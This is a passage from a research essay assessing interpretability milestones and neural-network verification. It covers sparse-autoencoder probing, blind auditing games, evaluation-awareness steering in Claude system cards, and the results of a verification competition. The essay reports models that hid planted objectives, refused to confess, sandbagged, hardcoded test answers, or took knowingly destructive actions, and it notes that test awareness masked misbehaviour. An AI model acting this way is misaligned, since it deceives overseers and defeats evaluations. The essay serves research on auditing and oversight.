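Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best test of how useful milestones are, because the field put so much work into them and measured its progress throughout. An SAE takes a network's activity, a list of a few thousand numbers, and rewrites it using features from a set that may contain 16,000 or a million. Researchers hoped these features would be the concepts the network actually uses.

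No one has a list of a network's true concepts to compare with, so researchers scored SAEs on how closely the sum of the active features matched the original activity and how few features were needed. Using fewer features tends to worsen the match, and a better SAE improves this trade-off. Kantamneni and colleagues list seven successors to the original design, published between April and December 2024, and the trade-off improved over that period.

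The seven improvements are not independent evidence. Once a field has a number to optimise, competent groups will keep improving it whether or not it measures anything useful. After the first one or two improvements, the rest were almost as likely even if SAEs were not leading to anything useful. Treating each of the seven as a fresh result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would mistakenly multiply the odds by about 17, raising a 20 percent chance of being near practical use to 81 percent.

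Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which produced some of these designs, came to a similar view. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could deliver what it wanted. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible.

### What happened when researchers gave SAEs a job

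Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing, a task people already use network internals for. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the text has some property. Developers can use probes to watch for harmful requests, for example. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They trained probes on the activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on one of Meta's Llama models.

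For each task, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activity, from logistic regression, which finds the best weighted sum of the numbers, to a small neural network. A probe's score was how often it ranked a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

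Kantamneni and colleagues tested what an engineer would gain from having SAEs available. For each task, they picked the best baseline using one set of examples and tested it on another, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the choices. With plenty of clean data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

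The team had expected this, since an SAE discards some information and a baseline with enough data has little need of help. It therefore tried four harder settings in which a list of meaningful concepts ought to be an advantage:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** as few as 5 percent of the examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
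- **Changed conditions:** test examples unlike the training examples, for instance in another language.

SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of them. They often did worse than logistic regression in the changed conditions, and one case shows why. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a detector for the two English words than for the concept of a living room.

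An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. That study combined information from every word of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When they combined words too, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 percent to 19.6 percent. They then gave the baselines a better way of combining words, and the share fell to 8.7 percent. A year of work had improved SAEs' internal score, but the newer designs were only slightly better than old ones at probing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

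DeepMind's team ran its own test on a safety task, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe on the model's raw activity, a very simple method, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes restricted to a handful of SAE features almost matched it on familiar jailbreaks but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but not enough to close the gap.

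### Was it right to move on?

After these results, and after other groups reported failures in using SAEs to steer models and remove dangerous knowledge from them, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. The team thought the results did not justify SAEs' share of the field's effort, though it did not call them useless.

Marks objected that probing was a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that broke a network's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a linear probe already has all the information it needs. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a network's true concepts might give only a mild advantage. If a perfect SAE would probably have lost too, the loss is weak evidence that SAEs are bad.

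This is a fair criticism of the probing experiments taken alone. DeepMind's Neel Nanda replied that the decision rested on the whole record, in which several attempts at practical tasks had failed, the list of known flaws in SAEs was growing, and the few successes were niche or contrived. He argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for it should not have been so hard. With so many people looking for a use for SAEs, beating a simple method on some important task was an easy milestone, and missing it is a bad sign.

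SAEs still do one kind of work well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called them "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. For example, researchers studying made-up answers found features they hadn't been looking for, which showed whether a model recognised the name of a person or thing. Turning these features up or down could make the model invent facts or reply "I don't know" to easy questions. But simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

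SAEs also helped both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, which a probe could exploit. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that repeatedly conflicted with a standard set of grammar labels. Three language models checked a sample of those labels, and by their vote a quarter were wrong. Logistic regression could also find the bad labels, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Existing software also made the fault easier to notice with an SAE, which has some practical value for engineers with limited time.

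### Finding a planted secret

If SAEs are best at discovery, a fair test should involve discovering something unknown. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, a blind auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

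This looks like a strong milestone because an auditor of a real model would face much the same problem, but the materials were a weakness. The DeepMind team points out that the auditors' dataset included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the objective, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Marks agrees that searching the data by meaning was a good baseline. A developer looking for an objective that a model picked up by accident would have no such documents to find.

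In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. It played 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

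The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of games with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. The best reached 58 percent by having the model continue pieces of plain text as if it were not a chatbot. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internals, raised success from about 40 to 47 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, and gave little or no help on average elsewhere. One white-box tool, which steered the model towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22 percent because the steered models generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

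SAEs helped a great deal in one case, but other tools helped more. On one of the models biased against AI regulation, the investigator exposed the bias in 1 game out of 16 using chat alone. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because active features for AI governance and criticism of government showed it where to look. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools, and in 14 with a newer white-box tool. The SAE result would look like a fine milestone if it were reported without these comparisons.

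The AI investigator was part of the problem. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The SAE produced a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as AI agents improve. White-box tools could therefore become more useful without any advance in interpretability, because more capable agents would be using them.

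White-box methods might also become more necessary. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar game with biases planted in medical models. All three white-box methods helped with biases about race, but one of them, steering, lowered the investigator's success with biases about age. Black-box auditing worked best on the models that stated their bias most often. This fits with Sheshadri and colleagues' account of an earlier game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. White-box tools help most when a model doesn't disclose the behavior being investigated, but most of today's test models disclose theirs too readily to show this.

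### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-known practical success of work with model internals is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the audit, steering the model away from its awareness of tests raised measured misalignment from 0 to about 8 percent. Details in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, make this result both more convincing and more limited than the figure alone suggests.

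The main test had 100 scenarios designed to elicit unethical behaviour, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 its output stated that the scenario might be a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed, one at a time, 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were SAE features, and four came from subtracting the activity on one short prompt from the activity on a contrasting one, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

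Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most of them, suppression led to misbehaviour in 5 percent of scenarios or fewer, and for some it led to none. The highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause the effect. The control is less informative about the directions made from pairs of prompts, because their strengths were not matched to it.

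Steering had less effect in other scenarios, raising misbehaviour to a few percent on tests of research sabotage and leaving it at zero on tests of financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the main scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that its new model had improved, but that the original score of zero partly reflected the model's awareness that it was being tested. The company also could not rule out that the suppressed directions also represented something related to ethics, in which case suppressing them would directly cause some misbehaviour.

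Even with those doubts, this result belongs on Casper's fourth tier, because it did a job that the ordinary tests no longer could. It is much weaker evidence about whether full understanding is near. Nobody had to explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, and subtracting one direction would have been about as likely to work whether complete reverse-engineering was five or fifty years away. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a funder who gave full understanding a 20 percent chance of being near should still give it 20 percent.

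### Internals in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic has continued to examine the internals of its models before release. In April 2026, its researchers used an SAE to find features that influenced Claude Mythos Preview's actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among these features. Nanda considers SAEs good at this kind of exploratory work.

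In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If correct, this finding is valuable because knowingly breaking a rule and misunderstanding it can produce the same action but need different remedies. Anthropic also found in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far made only a modest difference to its behaviour.

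For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated audits. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a definite choice. 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

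These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that rightly criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers suppressed the awareness and measured how behaviour changed, whereas the 43 percent is a judge's interpretation of the model's internals. The figures for earlier models are no substitute for a baseline, because they show that Mythos 5.2 differs from its predecessors, but not that the internals revealed anything a judge would have missed by reading the transcripts alone.

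Regular use by a leading developer is still some evidence that interpretability is useful, because Anthropic's staff have little reason to keep running an analysis they learn nothing from. But the evidence is modest, since a company with a large interpretability team would probably publish such results even if their practical value were small.

### Payoffs or internal metrics

In December 2025, the DeepMind team drew the general lesson from SAEs that researchers should measure progress with proxy tasks. These are tasks where success can be measured on today's models and indicates progress towards a goal that matters later. Examples include extracting a planted objective and stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested. To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal, which is the likelihood test without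 the numbers. The team also wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be judged in the same way, by what it lets people do.

Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious version already has good metrics. One measures the quality of features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, predict its activity from the explanation alone, and replace the real activity in the network with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the network should work as well as before. The other metric, faithfulness, measures whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain.

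According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these metrics. Researchers therefore use weaker versions and gradually make them stricter. A well-known 2022 study of how a small model picks the name that completes a sentence found a circuit with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left whole layers of the model unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a slightly stricter test. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained its models to be simple, while the 2022 team studied an existing one.

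Gao's metrics are better than the scores that misled SAE researchers, because faithfulness tests whether an explanation is true, while reconstruction error only measures how much of the activity a tool captures. Gao's metrics could still mislead in the same way, because a field can spend years improving explanations of behaviours chosen for being easy to explain. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally far less readable than those in the published circuits. A score of zero for everything shows that there is plenty of room to improve, but not how much work it will take to raise it.

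The DeepMind team admits that proxy tasks have a matching weakness, in that researchers can get very good at the task without getting closer to the goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would score well on a careless test but fail against real deception. AuditBench contains something close to a real case, because testing only one group of its models would have made auditing look nearly solved. The best black-box tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of games against models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, probably because having a model continue plain text is a good way to get it to reproduce such documents. No tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 points against the models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

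Practical payoffs may also come from the part of a network that is easiest to understand. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some clear structure behind their main behaviours and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that its own successes came from the clear part. Understanding that part is enough to catch a particular problem, but it doesn't help much with the ambitious goal of full understanding, which requires explaining the messy part too. A decade of successful proxy tasks could therefore bring full understanding no closer.

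The two sides differ most over when usefulness should appear. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Suppose a funder agrees, and gives ambitious methods an 80 percent chance of having beaten simple ones on practical tasks by now if full understanding is near, and a 40 percent chance if it is far. If the funder began with a 20 percent estimate that full understanding is near, the failure of ambitious methods to beat simple ones should lower it to 8 percent. Gao's position suggests that the payoff comes late, so a funder who shares it might put the two chances at 30 and 25 percent, and the same failure would lower the 20 percent estimate only to 19. Both funders have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about what a nearly finished agenda looks like, and no experiment on today's models can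 settle that.

The DeepMind team's favourite example is the Sonnet 4.5 work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Lindsey told the team that this work began with curiosity about what would happen if the group steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds practical tasks helpful for checking a discovery at the end, but is wary of letting them direct the research before that. So success on a practical task can be a good milestone even if such tasks are a poor guide to what to work on next.

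### Results that would count for more

A good milestone for practical use would be a white-box tool clearly beating the best black-box tool on AuditBench's hardest models, then doing so again on models that someone else had trained by a different method. Such a result would be hard to attribute to luck or a quirk of the training. The gap between the two kinds of tool is the measure to watch, because a more capable AI investigator would improve with both.

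Another milestone could come from system cards, if a developer found a problem through a model's internals, showed that reviewers with only the transcripts had missed it, and measured how much intervening changed the model's behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came close. Results that meet this standard in several releases, from more than one company, would be very unlikely if the methods were still far from general use.

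Progress towards full understanding has separate milestones. Gao suggests that better metrics could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. This would have no practical use, because nobody needs to oversee GPT-1, but it would mean explaining the messy parts of the model as well as the clean ones. A smaller step would be any score above zero on the strictest faithfulness metric, for behaviours chosen at random rather than for looking simple. Another milestone would be solving the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network, which is still unsolved. Its advantage is that any solution must beat a simple baseline, random sampling.

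## How far does formal verification of neural networks reach?

A solution to the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network would estimate how often it goes wrong. Formal verification has the stricter goal of proving that a network never goes wrong on an allowed input. Researchers have still produced such proofs for networks hundreds of thousands of times larger, because they can often prove one property of a network without explaining how it works.

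A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ S for every x in X.

The verifier may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside S, or it may run out of time. In the stop-sign example, X contains every slightly altered version of the photograph, and S contains every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. The property being checked in this example is called local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes it as the most widely studied property.

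### Bounds and splits

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The output is just the size of x without its sign, so for x between −1 and 1 it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that it never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each neuron in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning that no output can fall outside it, but it is too loose to prove the property because it allows for both neurons outputting 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

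Splitting the inputs at x = 0 makes the bound exact. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron always outputs 0 and the total is x. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron always outputs 0 and the total is −x. The total lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, which together cover every input.

The split is unnecessary here if we use a method called CROWN, which bounds each neuron by straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x terms and leaves an upper bound of exactly 1. This bound is still loose at x = 0, where the true output is 0. In a deeper network, that looseness would carry over into the bounds on later layers.

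Slack in the bounds can grow very quickly with network depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted simple ranges for part of the CROWN calculation, the final bounds moved by less than 6 on a four-layer network and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. The bounds were sound in both cases, but those for the six-layer network would prove almost nothing.

Verifiers therefore still need to split the problem into cases, which takes a lot of computation because every neuron whose input can fall on either side of zero doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many neurons never switch within a small region, so real problems rarely involve that many cases. But in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take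 exponential time, so researchers don't expect to find a verifier that is fast on every network.

Modern verifiers split neurons into cases only when they have to. The most successful one, α,β-CROWN, starts with linear bounds and adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as it can. If the bounds don't prove the property, it splits one neuron into its two cases, computes new bounds for each, and drops any case where the new bounds prove the property. It repeats this on the remaining cases, thousands at a time, on a graphics processor (GPU). The proof is complete when no cases are left.

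### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. The team checked ten properties. Individual proofs took seconds to days, and some never finished.

ACAS Xu is now one of the easier problem sets in VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run every team's verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The competition had 25 scored problem sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 30 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of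 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it has every year since 2021, and the table gives its results on seven of the sets.

| What the network does | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
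| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | about 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies images (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

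Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. The sentence classifiers account for nearly a third of those problems, and without them it solved 91 percent. For 1,182 of the solved problems, the answer was a counterexample rather than a proof that the network is safe. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

These percentages don't measure how fast the field is moving, because participants vote on the problem sets each year and some proposers deliberately remove easy cases. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, for example, leave out images that basic linear bounds could handle. Ladner and colleagues list problem sets that track progress from year to year as an idea for future competitions. For now, network size is a rough measure. The largest network in 2026, VGG-16, dates from the 2022 edition, so the competition's upper limit hasn't risen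 in four years.

The ACAS Xu problems allow a comparison over time. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement since 2017, but better algorithms have helped too.

The competition now also includes a baseline called SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and then stops without splitting. It solved 46 percent of the main-track problems, so quite simple methods can achieve roughly half of what the best tool does.

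The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which solved 92 percent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of its parts are published techniques, so it is better evidence that AI speeds up the engineering than that AI supplies the missing ideas. Still, if two people can build a near-winning verifier in two months, any engineering that still separates this research from practical use could be done quickly.

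A proof from one of these tools is only as reliable as the tool. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains almost no false properties that could expose a faulty verifier, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

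### Has certified accuracy levelled off?

Another measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change would alter the answer. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets every colour value change by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind used interval bounds during training to reach about 50 percent for changes of 2 steps and 32 percent for 8 steps. By 2020 Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev had raised the 2-step figure to 60.5 percent. The strongest networks in a problem set that Konstantin Kaulen built for the 2026 competition reach 66.0 percent for 2 steps and 35.5 percent for 8. Other networks may do slightly better, but progress on 2 steps has slowed a lot, and progress on 8 steps has nearly stopped,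 with a gain of less than 4 points in eight years.

By Kaulen's figures, a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image ran out of time on only 1.3 percent of images for the best 8-step network. Even a perfect verifier could therefore raise that network's certified accuracy to at most 36.8 percent, so any large gain has to come from training a better network. The verifier matters more for 2 steps. It ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images for the wider of two networks, so a perfect verifier could raise that network's certified accuracy from 60.3 percent to at most 74.6 percent.

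Training for provability also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best 8-step network classifies only 57 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, while a conventionally trained network gets well over 90 percent. Few developers would accept that loss in a general-purpose product. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, certified accuracy is 28 percent even for changes of a single step.

### The scale gap

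A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, and memory is part of the reason for this scale gap. The competition's machines have at most 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, and standard verifiers must fit all the weights and bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two GPUs and got identical bounds with 34 to 39 percent less peak memory. Larger budgets and more work of this kind would let verifiers load much bigger networks.

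Loading a network is easier than proving something about it, though. The transformers in the competition have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region the proof must cover, and some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change.

Language models are transformers, whose attention steps are particularly hard to bound. In most networks, a layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. An attention head also multiplies uncertain values by each other, because it compares a "query" from one word with a "key" from another and both can vary. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two words. The paper also develops new bounds and tests them on all 144 attention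 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. These bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's, but each covers only one head, not the whole model.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further by bounding the next-word predictions of all of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the team tested whether small changes to those numbers could alter the prediction. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), their method certified 41.1 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 percent of cases, so the method probably failed to certify many cases where the property holds.

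The guarantees are limited. Zhang and colleagues used changes of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so the certified region contains no sentence except the original. The results for the whole model also rely on an error term that the team estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. The team found no counterexample in 450 checks, but the results are not a full proof because the error term is a sampled estimate.

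In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) made the model easier to verify instead. Somani trained a network the size of GPT-2 small with simpler components, removed a normalising step, and replaced a learned attention head with a short symbolic program. In this model, a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark. A solver verified it on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. The more interesting result is that small changes to the circuit's final internal state can't alter its choice, since anyone could check the answers on a fixed list by running the circuit.

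Somani acknowledges that the proof covers a rebuilt model and does not apply to an ordinary one. A circuit for closing brackets was much less tidy and matched the required behaviour exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. Other researchers are looking for a different approach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), for example, proposes translating transformers into simpler machines that are easier to analyse.

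In these results, verification has reached language models about the size of GPT-2, but only for one component, a tiny region or a rebuilt circuit. As with interpretability, model size is a poor guide to how much work remains. In verification, this is because the bounds loosen with depth at a rate that depends on the network.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Interpretability might reduce the computation needed for proofs. Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers, each between 1 and 64. There are about 17 million (64⁴) possible lists, and running the network on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is. If we know that the network attends most strongly to the largest number, we can verify this from the weights and then handle large groups of lists together.

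Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list. They wrote proofs that each guaranteed a minimum accuracy, using different amounts of understanding of the network. More understanding made the proofs shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Researchers can also use the method to grade an explanation, because a vague or mistaken one leads to a long proof or a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for that purpose and cites related later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

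The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network always leaves small errors that have no pattern. In practice these mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the worst direction. In a larger network, their sum would be too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful. The team suggests estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates take this approach, which gives up certainty.

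Proofs can help interpretability in return. Earlier researchers had given two attention heads in GPT-2 small the same label because both seemed to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 prompts under very small changes to the input. They certified that one head kept attending to the same word on every prompt, and that the other did so on only one prompt.

### The specification gap

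A verifier that could settle any precisely stated question about any network in a second would close the scale gap. A developer still couldn't use it to check whether a chatbot is honest, because nobody can yet write down S, the set of honest outputs. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to get the listener to believe, and neither can be determined from the words alone. This is the specification gap. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about generated text and images in general, where the properties are harder to define than in classification.

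The competition's sentence classifiers show how much of even a modest goal can be lost in making it precise. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, however they phrase the question. To make this precise, the proposers generated many rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the lists and required the network to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

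A proof for that box covers the rewordings the proposers generated but may miss others. A counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence. The proof applies only to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not to the language model that produces the numbers. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, so the remaining doubt is whether the box captures what the proposers meant.

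Faster verifiers do little about this because they check the same properties in less time. ACAS Xu proofs that took days now take seconds, but the main problem set still uses the original ten properties. In 2026 the competition adopted a more expressive specification language, which engineers can use to write properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same network. This is an improvement because it lets them ask, for instance, whether raising one input always raises the output. But the properties are still mathematical conditions on inputs and outputs, and nobody has reduced honesty to such conditions.

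Researchers might get around the problem by specifying a probability instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to prove bounds on how often a model produces rare unsafe outputs. This is closer to what an overseer wants than robustness to small changes, but something still has to decide which outputs are unsafe. If another network decides, the guarantee will be wrong wherever that network misclassifies outputs.

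Interpretability could in principle help if researchers found the part of a model that represents what the model takes to be true. A specification could then require the model's statements to match that representation, but the proof would depend on researchers having identified it correctly. A representation can be narrower than its label suggests, as with the sparse autoencoder feature for "living room" that did not respond to French.

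We at least have a measurable starting point for the scale gap, since we know what today's tools can do and how large frontier models are, but we have none for the specification gap. Defining honesty formally might take one good idea or prove impossible, and the size of the networks verified so far isn't evidence either way.

### Where proofs are already close to use

Defenders of formal verification can reply that most neural networks aren't chatbots. Verification can handle a small network in an aircraft, a vehicle or a power grid, and engineers can often state what they need from it in physical terms.

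Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied the competition's networks for predicting how long an aircraft part will last. The properties to be verified include a limit on how far small errors in the sensor readings can shift the prediction. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set. In another set, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. It also solved 68 of 69 problems about networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid. Some of the control problems cover every state the system can be in, which is a far stronger requirement than robustness to small changes in one photograph.

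Proof compares well with testing, the simplest alternative. Trying 100 values for each of ACAS Xu's five inputs would take 10 billion runs and still leave gaps between the values. A verifier covers the gaps too, often in seconds. In separate competitions, verification tools check controllers together with the machines they steer, where errors can build up over time. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that results had improved from the year before, with some tools running up to ten times faster.

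The competition networks are still some way from the real systems they represent. A second small network approximates the drone's physics, and one set of robot-vision problems moves the camera by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Collins presents its networks as a realistic case for future aircraft, but they are not yet flying. For small networks with physical specifications, the research looks close to practical use, and much of the remaining work is to satisfy regulators and connect the proofs to real machines.

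That is a success, but it doesn't help much with overseeing frontier models. The researchers who proposed the sentence classifiers suggest using small verified networks as filters for larger systems, which would guarantee the filter's behaviour but leave the larger model unverified. Max Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that we should stop assuming we will deploy powerful networks directly, and instead have them write programs that we can verify.

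## What separates proofs about software from guarantees about AI in the world?

Max Tegmark's advice to have networks write programs that we can verify looks much more practical now than it did in 2024. During 2026, language models wrote well over a hundred million lines of machine-checked proof about ordinary software. Guaranteed safe AI also needs proofs, but they have to cover an AI system's effects on the world. Such proofs require an accurate description of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe, and skill at writing proofs doesn't provide either one.

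### A guarantee for one warm room

Dalrymple and colleagues build every guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a room, and the room must never become more than 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. That limit is the specification. For the world model, let x be the difference between the two temperatures. Each hour the room keeps at most 90 percent of the difference, the heater adds at most 2 degrees, and sunshine, people and everything else add at most 1. An hour later the difference is x′, where

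x′ ≤ 0.9x + 2 + 1.

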